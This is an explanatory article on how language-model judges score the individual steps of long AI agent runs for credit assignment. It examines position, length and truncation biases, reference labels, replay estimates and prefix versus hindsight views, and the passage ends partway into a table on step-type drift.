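# Position, length and truncation effects when language-model judges assign credit to the steps of long agent runs

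## How a language model gives credit to the steps of an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as writing a command or calling a tool, and reading the results. It repeats this until it gives a final answer or runs out of budget. People who train agents, or who want to know why one failed, have to work out which of its actions helped and which did harm. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call this *credit assignment*, which means dividing credit or blame for an outcome among the actions that led to it.

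One way to assign credit is to give a second language model the record of the agent's run and ask it to score each action. The score can depend on factors unrelated to the action's merit, such as its position in the record, its length, or whether the second model received that part of the record at all.

### Runs, steps and judges

The full record of an attempt is a *trajectory*, or run. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as

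$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

where $o_0$ is the task prompt, each $a_t$ is something the agent wrote, and each $o_{t+1}$ is what came back. A *step* is one turn by the agent, usually some reasoning and a tool call, with the result that follows. The *horizon* of a task is the number of steps it takes.

One could also score single tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time, but the environment reacts only to finished turns. Some statistical evidence also supports scoring whole turns. Ren and colleagues trained a search agent together with a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from each point in the run. Over 2,048 runs, a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within a run was between turns. These runs were short, averaging about eight turns.

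Many are much longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods, puts the typical agent run at ten to over 100 turns and 100,000 to 1 million tokens. By setting, the survey's ranges are these:

| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| Simulated households and shops (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
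| Websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Desktop computer use (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

A run in a simulated shop can use fewer tokens than a single answer to a hard mathematics problem, so a finding about agents does not necessarily apply to long runs.

A *judge* is a language model used to score a run or its steps. It may be a general model prompted for the task or a *process reward model*, which is trained to score intermediate steps. *Outcome reward models* score only the result. *ARCO* (2026) traces process reward models back to verifiers of mathematical steps, and much of the best measurement of them still comes from mathematics. In the standard form that *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) gives for data-analysis agents, the model takes in the history $h_t$ and the current step, and returns a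 reward $r_t$. Adding up or averaging these rewards gives a score for the run. This form gives the judge a *prefix view*, meaning that it receives the run only up to the step it is scoring. A judge with a *hindsight view* receives the whole run, including the ending.

Scoring scales vary. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses three values: +1 for a step that is correct and advances the task, 0 for a reasonable step that makes little difference (such as trying a valid web address that returns an error), and −1 for a wrong or harmful step. Human experts used this scale to label 8,509 steps from 1,000 tool-using runs, and two experts working independently agreed on 89.1% of steps. These labels let researchers compute a judge's *signed bias*, its average score minus the average human label. A negative value means the judge is too strict. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as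 judges and found a marked bias towards positive labels, and so towards leniency.

Many judges work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate a reward for a final answer, in which the judge scores each criterion between 0 and 1 and the reward is the weighted average of those scores. For example, weights of 2, 1 and 1 with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 give a reward of 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. This reward rates the answer as a whole. To give credit to individual steps, the judge also has to identify which steps made the answer pass or fail a criterion, as in the training method that Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues describe in *DRACO* (2026).

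### Why one reward gives every step the same credit

The usual reward for training an agent is much cruder than any of this. It is one number at the end, such as 1 if the agent's code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, turns that number into an *advantage*, which tells the algorithm how much more or less likely to make an action. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and the advantage of run $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

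$$\hat{A}_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j)$$

Some versions, including the one in *DRACO*, also divide by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, if the agent makes eight attempts and four pass, each failed run has an advantage of −0.5. The formula doesn't distinguish between steps, so every token the agent wrote in a failed run gets −0.5, whether it belongs to the mistake that caused the failure or to a good search an hour earlier.

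To treat steps differently, the algorithm needs a separate advantage $A_t$ for each. The simplest policy-gradient update that uses one is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model writes $a_t$ after the history $h_t$. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make $a_t$ more probable. A positive $A_t$ moves them in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The log-probability of $a_t$ is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so $A_t$ multiplies the gradient for every token the agent wrote in step $t$. The tool's reply becomes part of the history, but the sum leaves out its tokens because the agent did not write them. Uniform credit is the special case in which all the $A_t$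 are equal.

In theory there is a right value for $A_t$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the advantage as

$$A_t = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$$

where $V$ is the reward to expect from the present point in the run if the agent carries on as it normally does, and $Q$ is the reward to expect once it has taken this particular action. If an agent had a 50% chance of success before a step and has 10% after choosing it, the step's advantage is −0.4. A routine step that leaves the chance where it was has an advantage of zero, even in a run that fails.

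Uniform credit is correct on average. Schulman and colleagues list the total reward of the whole run as one of the valid weights in the update. Over enough runs, a harmless step appears in both successes and failures, so the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel. But the credit for each action is noisy because it also reflects the effects of everything before and after it, and the noise gets worse as the horizon grows. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, gives this noise as the reason for the field's interest in scoring steps. *Forge* (2026), the Chinese AI company MiniMax's account of its own training system, calls assigning credit within a 200,000-token context "mathematically precarious". It is harder to say how much the noise grows. Zhang estimates that the signal per action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn run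 than in a single-turn one, but elsewhere in the same survey denies that any multiplier based on horizon alone holds in general. The second statement is safer, since the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different actions correlate.

A uniform penalty on a failed run also penalizes its correct steps. Gandhi and colleagues write that most steps in failed runs are correct, but the human labels in *AgentProcessBench* support this for only one of its four task sets, a test of calling software functions, where the share was 64.3%. It was 47.3% in customer-service tasks and 27.1% and 25.5% in the two sets of research questions, so even in the lowest set, about a quarter of the penalized steps would be correct. These shares probably understate how many steps were sound on their own, because the annotators marked every later step that depended on an error as −1 until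 the agent corrected the error.

A judge's step scores can reduce noise, but they also introduce the judge's systematic errors. Schulman and colleagues, who were training simulated robots, considered systematic error worse than noise, because more samples reduce noise but a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution however many samples there are. Position and length effects are systematic, so they are more worrying than a judge's random errors.

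### Other ways to assign credit

Asking a language model to judge the steps is one of many ways to assign credit. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers: 23 on reasoning within a single answer, 40 on agents or a mixture of the two, and six on several agents working together. It treats process reward models as credit assignment methods and sorts methods by how they produce credit scores.

Monte Carlo methods restart the model from the middle of a run many times and count the successes. This is comparatively simple in mathematics, where there is little to restore besides the text so far, but restarting an agent also means restoring files, web pages and databases. It also takes a lot of computation. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) needed an average of 331 resumed runs per failed run to chart how its chance of success changed. Temporal-difference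 methods avoid most of the restarts by training a critic to predict the final reward and crediting each step with the change in that prediction. AgentPRM, which does this for agents, is reportedly eight times as sample-efficient as labelling steps by restarts. Game-theoretic methods use the Shapley value, which is a segment's average contribution over every order in which the segments could be added. Computing it exactly for 60 steps would mean evaluating 2^60 combinations, about a billion billion, so in practice these methods estimate it from a sample. Information-theoretic methods look for steps where the model's uncertainty was high or where it learned a lot.

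The judge belongs to what the survey calls the LLM-as-critic family, and it is attractive because it needs only the text. TARL, which has a judge evaluate each turn of a tool-using agent during training, reports a gain of more than 6% in the task completion rate. The training also included mathematics problems, so the judge may not account for all of the gain. Zhang argues that a language model's description of how a run would have gone after a different action is only a proxy until someone has calibrated it against real restarts.

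### Position, length and truncation effects

Ideally, a step's score would depend only on its quality. A *position effect* is a change in the score caused by the step's position in the run, with its quality held fixed. For example, a judge shows a position effect if it gives equally good file searches 0.8 at step 5 and 0.6 at step 50. A *length effect* is a change caused by the number of words or steps, again at fixed quality, as when a judge scores a wordy step above an equally good terse one, or a padded run above an equally good direct one. A *truncation effect* is a change caused by cutting or compressing the run before the judge reads it. Truncation is necessary when the run exceeds the judge's *context window*, the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once.

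The main difficulty is holding step quality fixed. Late steps in a failed run are often worse because they build on an earlier mistake, and the labelling rule in *AgentProcessBench* requires them to score lower. A judge whose scores fall towards the end of failed runs may therefore be scoring those steps correctly.

"Position bias" has another meaning in the literature on judges, the tendency to prefer whichever of two answers comes first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for it with pairs of similar answers written by the same model, and most judges favoured the first. Some newer judges still show this bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions (72%). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (59%), which could easily be chance. *DIAL* (2026) cites evidence that the size of the effect also varies with the task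 and with how close the two answers are.

All of that concerns comparisons between single responses, where the position effect is easy to check by swapping the two answers and asking again. In a run, the position effect concerns the scores of steps within one record, and those steps can't be swapped. Step 50 depends on the 49 before it, so the record would make no sense with step 50 at the front. A judge that passes the swap test could still score early and late steps differently. The same 2023 work also described "verbosity bias", a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. That is closer to the length effect, but the evidence is still about single answers.

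### An invented run of 60 steps

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate how the effects combine. An agent tries to fix a bug in a software project and fails after 60 steps. Each step, including the tool's reply, is 4,000 tokens long, so the run has 240,000 tokens. At step 14 the agent reads a file, mistakes it for the source of the bug, and spends the rest of the run working on it. The judge has a context window of 128,000 tokens.

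Step 14 is the run's *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned the failure into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced this idea in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Their test is to replace the mistaken action with a correct one, let the later actions adjust, and check whether the run now succeeds. *CORRECT* (2025) uses the same definition. Finding this step is hard for a language model. In failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, the best automated method that Zhang and colleagues tried picked the right step 14.2% of the time.

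The example's proportions are ordinary. The coding agent that Shen and colleagues studied averaged 61 steps per run over 1,200 runs. In the failed runs they charted, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through, though they define it a little differently, as the step where the agent's chance of success falls most. In the example, it is step 14 of 60, or 23% of the way through. Their agent had a window of 131,072 tokens, so its runs could not easily be as long in tokens as the invented one, but the invented run is well within the survey's range for software bugs. The example assumes that the agent has a larger window than its judge.

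At 4,000 tokens each, 32 steps would fill the judge's window, leaving no room for the instructions and the rubric. The developer therefore has to omit or shorten at least 28 of the 60 steps. If the developer keeps only the end of the run, the judge receives steps 29 to 60 at best. It can find many problems in those steps, but it can't find step 14 because that step was cut.

The first task in building or checking a judge for runs like this one is to decide what the correct score for step 14 would be, and whether the judge should read the run only up to that step or all the way to the failure. Without that reference, nobody can tell a drifting score from an accurate one. The next task is to check for position effects by comparing early steps with late ones, and then to check the effects of wordy steps and padded runs. After that come the problem of the 112,000 tokens that do not fit and the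 question of whether a judge tuned on short runs still works on long ones. It makes sense to use the scores as $A_t$ in the update only after these checks, because any remaining error will train the agent. The last task is to ask how much of the evidence behind each check comes from agent runs.

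## Deciding what a correct score would be and what the judge should see

Nobody can measure a judge's bias without a reference score for each step. Because the quality of an agent's work can itself change during a run, the number to compare across positions is not the judge's average score but its signed bias in each part of the run:

$$b(P) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P} (s_t - r_t)$$

Here $P$ is a set of steps, such as the first half, $s_t$ is the judge's score for step $t$, and $r_t$ is the reference score. Any position pattern in the reference scores directly affects $b$.

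The two main candidates for $r_t$ are step *correctness* and step *contribution*. Correctness is whether the agent called a suitable tool, read the result properly and followed its instructions. Contribution is how much the step changed the chance of success, which the advantage $A_t$ measures. A correct step contributes nothing if the run was already certain to fail, and a wrong step contributes nothing if the agent would have recovered anyway.

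In the invented run of 60 steps, suppose the agent had a 50% chance of success until it misread the file at step 14, and a 10% chance afterwards. Correctness also comes in two versions, depending on whether good work that rests on an earlier mistake counts as wrong:

| Step | Correctness, each step on its own | Correctness, errors carried forward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8: a sensible search | +1 | +1 | about 0 |
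| 14: misreads the file | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 40: a clean edit to the wrong file | +1 | −1 | about 0 |

If a judge gives step 40 a score of +1, that score is exactly right by the first standard and as wrong as possible by the second. By the contribution standard, the step should have received no credit.

### Human labels of correctness

*AgentProcessBench* has the best available human labels for agent steps. Fan and colleagues collected 1,000 runs by having five agents each attempt the same 200 tasks, 50 from each of four existing test sets: HotpotQA and GAIA (research questions), BFCL (calling software functions) and τ²-Bench (customer service). The runs are short, averaging 8.5 steps, and even the failed customer-service runs average only 15.8.

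Two experts labelled each run and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was 89.1%, equivalent to a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, which corrects for chance agreement. Each expert could consult the official solution and the labels that three language models had given the same run, which might have pulled them towards the same answers. To check, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the models' labels, and the new labels matched the old ones on 84.06% of steps. The experts were also not simply copying the models, since the final human labels matched the three models' labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps.

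The best of the 20 judges, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning switched on, matched 81.6% of the labels, which is close to the rate at which a new group of human experts matched them. Overall agreement is therefore no longer very informative about a judge at that level, though the direction of its errors still is.

The errors lean towards leniency. Fan and colleagues broke down the mistakes of two judges and found that steps labelled 0 were the hardest to score, and that the judges tended to give them +1. They say this is probably because the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent does or doesn't use a page it retrieved.

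Constant leniency of this kind can look like a position effect. Suppose a judge gives +1 instead of −1 to 30% of wrong steps, regardless of position, and makes no other mistakes. If 20% of early steps are wrong, the signed bias there is 0.3 × 2 × 0.2 = +0.12. If 70% of late steps are wrong, it is +0.42. This difference comes entirely from the share of wrong steps, so a test for position effects has to compare steps with the same label.

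### The rule that carries errors forward

*AgentProcessBench* labels a step −1 if it depends on an earlier mistake that was not corrected. With this rule, annotators don't have to decide how good a step is when its premise is false, and the labels don't reward good work based on a mistake. The rule can also make −1 labels more common late in a run, because later steps have more earlier steps whose mistakes they could depend on.

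In the 60-step run, say that steps 1 to 13 are all correct. The agent never notices its mistake, so steps 14 to 60 all get −1. The average label is (13 − 17) / 30 = −0.13 in the first half and −1 in the second. Now suppose a judge rates every step on its own merits by a standard that never changes. It agrees with the labels up to step 14, then gives steps 15 to 60 an average of +0.5, because most of them are competent work on the wrong file. Each of those scores is 1.5 above the label. The first half contains 16 of them and the second half 30, so the signed bias is:

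- first half: 16 × 1.5 / 30 = +0.8
- second half: 30 × 1.5 / 30 = +1.5

The judge appears to become nearly twice as lenient as the run goes on. Against labels that also rated each step on its own merits, its bias would be zero in both halves. Conversely, a judge that carried errors forward perfectly would look increasingly strict against such labels, with a bias of −0.8 in the first half and −1.5 in the second.

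The shape of this false drift depends on where agents first go wrong, which varies by task. Fan and colleagues found that many first errors in the research questions came at step 1, often from a badly formed tool call, while first errors in customer service tended to come later. A plot of bias by position that pools the four test sets would therefore partly reflect which test set dominates at each position.

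Carrying errors forward also makes a run's total depend on how long the agent persists. The labels in the example add up to 13 − 47 = −34. If the agent had given up at step 20, they would have added up to 13 − 7 = +6, for the same mistake and the same failure. Contributions behave differently. If the environment is deterministic and the only reward $R$ comes at the end, each advantage is the change in expected reward from one step to the next, and the changes cancel in sequence:

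$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} A_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\left[V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)\right] = R - V(h_0)$$

The value after the last step is $R$. For the invented run, the total is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, whether the agent stops at step 20 or step 60. Step 14 accounts for −0.4, and the other −0.1 is spread over the steps in which the agent's remaining chance of success fell to zero.

Fan and colleagues did test the rule, though for a different purpose. They had three judges score the steps of eight attempts at each GAIA task, with and without carrying errors forward, and used the scores to help pick one attempt per task. The share of tasks for which the chosen attempt was successful changed as follows:

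| Judge | Errors carried forward | Each step on its own |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% |

They conclude that the rule helps when the judge is good enough to trace how one error leads to others. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The percentages are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that there were 53 tasks. If so, the three differences amount to two, seven and three tasks. The test also concerns choosing between whole runs, where a long string of −1s at the end usefully marks a run that went wrong early and never recovered. Training on the same −1s as step credit would discourage every competent edit after step 14.

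Anyone collecting new labels can avoid the choice by having annotators score each step on its own merits and record the step number of any earlier error it depends on. Those labels are enough to compute either version of correctness, so a judge's scores can be compared with the version it was told to follow.

### Replaying the run from a step

Contribution needs a different kind of reference, because annotators cannot see what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Executed replay* finds out with the kind of restarts that Monte Carlo methods use. From the state just before step $t$, the experimenter has the agent repeat its original action and carry on to the end several times, then does the same with other actions that the agent might have taken. With four alternatives, the estimate is

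$$A_{\text{replay}}(t) = \bar{R}(\text{original action}) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\bar{R}(\text{alternative } k)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the share of continuations that succeed. If the original action leads to success in 4 of 16 continuations and the alternatives in 8, 6, 10 and 8 of 16, the estimate is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. This is close to $A_t$ but not identical. The baseline $V$ weights each action by how likely the agent is to choose it, and includes the original action, whereas replay gives the four alternatives equal weight.

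Many environments don't allow this, and Chenchen Zhang's survey lists limited replay among the main difficulties of training agents. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Heady Zhang, 2026) used ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where a program can restore an earlier state. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, and runs could last up to 50 turns.

The first round covered 50 runs with three continuations per action. Of 2,034 turns, 13.1% produced no estimate because the agent did not come up with four different valid alternatives in 300 tries. The agent was unusually sure of its action at those turns, so replay provides the least information about its most settled habits. With only three continuations, three failures also rule out very little, because an action with a 63% chance of success would fail all three times about 5% of the time (0.37³). Zhang could distinguish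 the effect of the action from zero at only 24 of the 1,768 turns with an estimate.

The second round tested fewer turns in more depth, using 172 turns from 43 runs, with five actions per turn and 16 continuations per action. Zhang did all of this twice to check one set of replays against the other, for a total of 27,520 continuations, which took about 28 hours on a data-centre GPU. The estimates from the two sets had a Pearson correlation of 0.736, but their rank correlation, which considers only the order of the turns, was 0.330. Zhang had decided beforehand to count a rank correlation below 0.5 as unstable. The two correlations probably differ because a few large effects appear in both sets while many small ones change order by chance. Even with 16 continuations per action, no more than three of the 172 turns in either set had an effect clearly different from zero.

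So replay is a noisy reference too. It is better at confirming that a suspected step mattered a great deal than at ranking all the steps of a run. Running more continuations reduces its noise, whereas repeating a judge's scoring doesn't reduce the judge's bias, but replay takes a lot of computation. Replaying all 60 steps of the invented run at this depth would take 60 × 5 × 16 = 4,800 continuations, each a software session of up to 60 steps, compared with 80 continuations for step 14 alone.

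Zhang compared a judge's scores with replay estimates from the first round, which used three continuations per action. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored each turn +1, 0 or −1. Zhang computed the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the replay estimates within each run. The median was 0.114 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.168) over the 32 runs where this was possible. Randomly shuffling the judge's scores within each run rarely gave a median that high (adjusted p = 0.0024). The judge's scores therefore contained some information about which steps mattered, but not much. The deeper replays don't give a precise estimate of the correlation, because Zhang could calculate it for only 13 of the 43 runs and the interval ran from 0 to 0.775.

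The abstract of the paper's first version reported that no credit signal, including judge scores, identified the steps that mattered better than chance. Zhang had decided in advance to dismiss any signal whose confidence interval overlapped that of a shuffled copy of itself, and the judge's did. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the signals is real. The current version instead reports modest positive alignment.

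A correlation of 0.114 doesn't measure how often the judge was wrong. Noise in the replays lowers it by an unknown amount, and Zhang withdrew an attempted correction for this after it failed a simulation test. The judge's prompt also asked about correctness, so even a perfect answer might not have matched each step's contribution. The scores also depend on which model is the judge. When GPT-4.1 scored some of the same runs, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.484 with Qwen's.

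A more practical test is whether the judge can find a good place to intervene. For each of 30 failed runs, Zhang went back to whichever of four candidate steps the judge had scored lowest and substituted the alternative action that had done best in one of two sets of replays. In the other set, that action succeeded 10.4% of the time, against 6.9% when the step was chosen at random. The interval for this 3.5-point gain runs from 0 to 9, so there may be no real improvement. The judge scored steps on a scale of only three values, and in 27 of the 30 runs it gave its lowest score to more than one step. Zhang broke these ties by taking the earliest step, which strongly influenced which step was blamed and always favoured early ones.

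Zhang also tested directly whether the gap between the judge's credit and the replay estimate changed with the turn's position. The p-value was 0.019 before correcting for the six tests in the group and 0.058 after. This result is a reason to look for a position effect in agent runs, but it is not enough evidence to report one.

### Prefix view or hindsight view

Once the reference is settled, the judge needs to see enough of the run to estimate it. In the prefix view, the judge of step 14 sees the file and the agent's interpretation of it. That is enough to catch the mistake if the file plainly contradicts the interpretation. But if the file really did look like the source of the bug, a fair judge may well score the step 0 or +1, because the mistake would become clear only from the later failures.

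In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two views on recorded ALFWorld runs. Their judges were six *decision models*, which return a probability or a choice among options instead of written text. Three were products built to do this, and three were general language models prompted to answer in the same form. The most detailed results are for JEV, one of the products.

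One task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug in cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV scored from 0 to 1 whether each action had helped, first with the run up to the action, then with the action's own result added, and finally with the whole run:

| Step | Action | Prefix | With its result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look around | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
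| 2 | look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3 | go to the coffee machine | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 4 | take the mug | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5 | go to the cabinet | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 6 | put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7 | take the mug out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9 | open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10 | heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
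| 11 | go to the cabinet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 12 | put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Given only the prefix, JEV rated the premature placement at step 6 far above the necessary trip to the microwave. Giving it the whole run corrected most of this, but step 6 still scored higher than step 8. The useless second look scored low throughout because the prefix already shows that it adds nothing.

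The two views also give opposite position trends for the same twelve actions. In the prefix view, the first six steps average 0.62 and the last six average 0.40. In the whole-run view, the first six average 0.56 and the last six 0.69. This is only one run, but someone who plotted the scores without a reference could conclude that the judge becomes harsher at later steps if they used the prefix view, or more generous if they used the whole-run view.

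Over 167 runs, adding an action's own result moved the action by an average of 1.95 places in its run's ranking, and showing the whole run moved it by 3.30. "Prefix" can therefore mean the run up to an action either with or without that action's result. Liu and colleagues cut the run off before the result, whereas a step, as defined earlier, includes it. A judge's instructions should specify which is meant.

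### The question matters as much as the view

Liu and colleagues also varied the question. The Value version asks how likely the agent is to complete the task if it takes this action and then carries on. The Progress version asks whether the action made a useful contribution. They put both questions to JEV for 462 runs, with the whole run visible. Each run contained at least one action that achieved a subgoal and at least one that changed nothing, which they identified from the recorded states of the game, not from a judge's opinion.

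| Question | Achieved a subgoal | Other actions | Changed nothing | Gap within a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 | 0.05 |
| Did the action help? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 | 0.36 |

The first question hardly separates useful actions from useless ones. In the earlier notation, it asks for $Q(h_t, a_t)$, but credit requires the advantage $A_t$. The question is even less useful when the judge sees the whole run, because the ending gives the same answer for every step. All six models showed a wider gap between useful and useless actions with the second question, and the same combination of question and view also produced the best-trained agents.

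The 0.36 is limited evidence because it compares only the two kinds of action that are easiest to tell apart. It doesn't measure how JEV treats harmful actions or the large middle group. Separating two averages is also easier than sorting individual steps. When Liu and colleagues checked whether Decider v1.2, another purpose-built model, had ranked the subgoal actions at the top of each run, it missed 36.5% of them. The runs had at most 30 actions, so we don't know whether the result holds at 60 or 200 steps.

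### When the ending colours every score

A judge given the hindsight view, which includes the run's outcome, may mark down every step of a failed run and mark up every step of a successful one. Its scores would then mostly repeat the outcome reward, which the training algorithm already has.

Liu and colleagues removed the environment's success labels from what the judge received. They also included a warning in the Progress question that "Later failure does not erase earlier useful progress", along with a similar one about success and needless detours. Removing the labels doesn't fully hide the outcome, since a reader can usually tell from the last few steps how a run ended. The warnings also make the Progress and Value questions harder to compare, because the Value question had no similar warnings.

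Their results do not show whether the precautions worked. If the ending raises or lowers every score in a run by the same amount, the gap between useful and useless actions in that run stays at 0.36, and the shift appears only in comparisons across runs. A related result has the same weakness. When the judges scored the first action of agents that had to choose between an easy subgoal and a necessary one, JEV's average rose from 0.41 with the prefix view to 0.59 with the whole run. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the judge recognising the action's value, but they included only successful runs, so the average would also have risen if seeing a success simply raised every score. The mug example suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since the scores for steps 3 to 6 fell.

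Fan and colleagues mixed the two views in their judge prompt. They included the whole run, but told the judge to assess each step only on the information available at that point, and then to carry errors forward. They did not test whether the judges could ignore what came later. The human labels also involve hindsight, because the annotators had the official solutions.

Problems also arise when the judge and the people checking it see different amounts of the run. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), judges looked for errors in customer-service and data-science runs, seeing only the run up to each step. Human experts who had the whole run then checked each error the judges reported. They agreed with the strongest judge about the error's location roughly 88% of the time, and about both its location and the explanation about 65% of the time. Some of the disagreements may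 concern facts that came out only later, which the judge could not have known. The experts also checked only the errors the judges reported, so a judge could miss most of the errors in a run and still do well on this measure.

If a run can be replayed, a tester can check for outcome colouring by resuming it repeatedly from, say, step 30 until one continuation succeeds and another fails. The judge then scores steps 1 to 29 twice, once with each ending. Those steps are identical in the two records, so their correctness and contribution are too. A difference in the scores is not always bias, because an ending can reveal something relevant, such as where the bug was. But an ending adds no information about a step like the second look around the kitchen. If the judge scores a step like that higher when the run succeeds than when it fails, it is scoring the outcome.

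The prefix view avoids this problem, and it is the only one available to a judge that must approve actions before the agent takes them. For assigning credit after the run has ended, the evidence better supports showing the judge the whole run and asking what each step contributed, as long as the judge passes a test of this kind. In both views, the amount of information the judge has depends on the step's position. In the invented run, the prefix is 56,000 tokens for step 14 and 240,000 for step 60, while in the hindsight view the judge sees 46 steps after step 14 and one after step 59.

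## Checking whether scores drift between early and late steps

The basic check for a position effect is to compute the signed bias $b(P)$ separately for each part of the run. Because runs differ in length, the tester first converts step numbers to a common scale. Step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps has the normalised position $t/T$, which puts it in fifth number

$$k = \lceil 5t/T \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the invented run of 60 steps, each fifth has 12 steps, and the decisive error at step 14 is in the second fifth. The tester pools the steps in each fifth across all runs and computes $b$ for each. A judge with no position effect should have about the same bias in all five, as long as the comparison is between steps with the same reference label.

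Normalised position, $t/T$, is 0.8 for both step 4 of 5 and step 48 of 60. If drift comes from the amount of text before a step, those two steps have little in common, so it is worth repeating the calculation with the step number or the number of preceding tokens instead.

The margin of error needs care because steps from the same task are not independent. A judge that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake on every step of every attempt. A standard error clustered by task allows for this:

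$$\mathrm{SE}(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i - b)\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the judge's score minus the reference score for step $i$, $b$ is the signed bias, $n$ is the number of steps in the fifth, and $g$ indexes the tasks. The formula sums the deviations within each task before squaring them, so errors in the same direction accumulate. Clustering by task is safer than clustering by run, because eight attempts at one task share its difficulties.

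*LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) clustered standard errors by problem in regressions on 1,000 mathematics steps, which made them 3 to 3.5 times as large. Its judge was wrong about whether a step was sound 21% of the time. At that error rate, a tester would need about 225 labelled steps per fifth for a standard error of 3 percentage points if steps were independent. If clustering triples the standard error, the tester needs nine times as many, or about 2,000.

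### A drift of 35 points on mathematics

The same work measures drift in the most detail, though in mathematics rather than agent runs. Murugaboopathy and colleagues had GPT-5-mini (the exact version in their settings is gpt-5.4-mini) grade 594,690 steps from PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to mathematics problems in which people rated individual steps. The steps came from 90,340 solutions to 11,267 problems. The model received each step with the steps before it (a prefix view) and marked it sound or unsound.

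| Part of the solution | Steps | Sound, by human rating | Sound, by GPT-5-mini | Signed bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 169,941 | 89.7% | 92.4% | +2.7 |
| Second | 134,252 | 92.3% | 88.3% | −4.0 |
| Third | 127,571 | 92.3% | 82.0% | −10.4 |
| Fourth | 114,709 | 91.2% | 74.1% | −17.2 |
| Last fifth | 48,217 | 92.1% | 59.9% | −32.2 |

The human ratings barely change along the solution, while the model goes from slightly lenient to very strict. The overall bias of −8.2 points mostly hides this drift, because the last fifth contains only 8% of the steps. The correlation between position and error was also modest, at −0.25 on a sample of 1,000 steps. Each verdict is either right or wrong, so even a large drift in the averages produces a modest correlation.

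Constant leniency or strictness can't explain the pattern. On the 1,000-step sample, GPT-5-mini marked 84.3% of sound steps and 78.6% of unsound steps as sound. If those rates held at every position, the small changes in the share of sound steps would move the bias by less than 3 points. GPT-5-mini was also a poor grader. It was only 5.7 points more likely to mark a step as sound when the step really was sound, whereas that likelihood differed by 32.5 points between the first fifth and the last.

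A judge with this pattern would mislead anyone looking for the decisive error in the invented run. At the table's rates, it would mark about 12 of the 60 steps as unsound, with about one in the first fifth and five in the last. Most of the marked steps would come long after step 14, however good the later steps were.

### Which kinds of step drift most

Murugaboopathy and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini sort the steps into six types. Setup steps define variables, strategy steps choose an approach, inference steps draw a deduction, and restatements rephrase something without adding to it. The other two types are computation and verification. The signed bias in points was:

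| Step type | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
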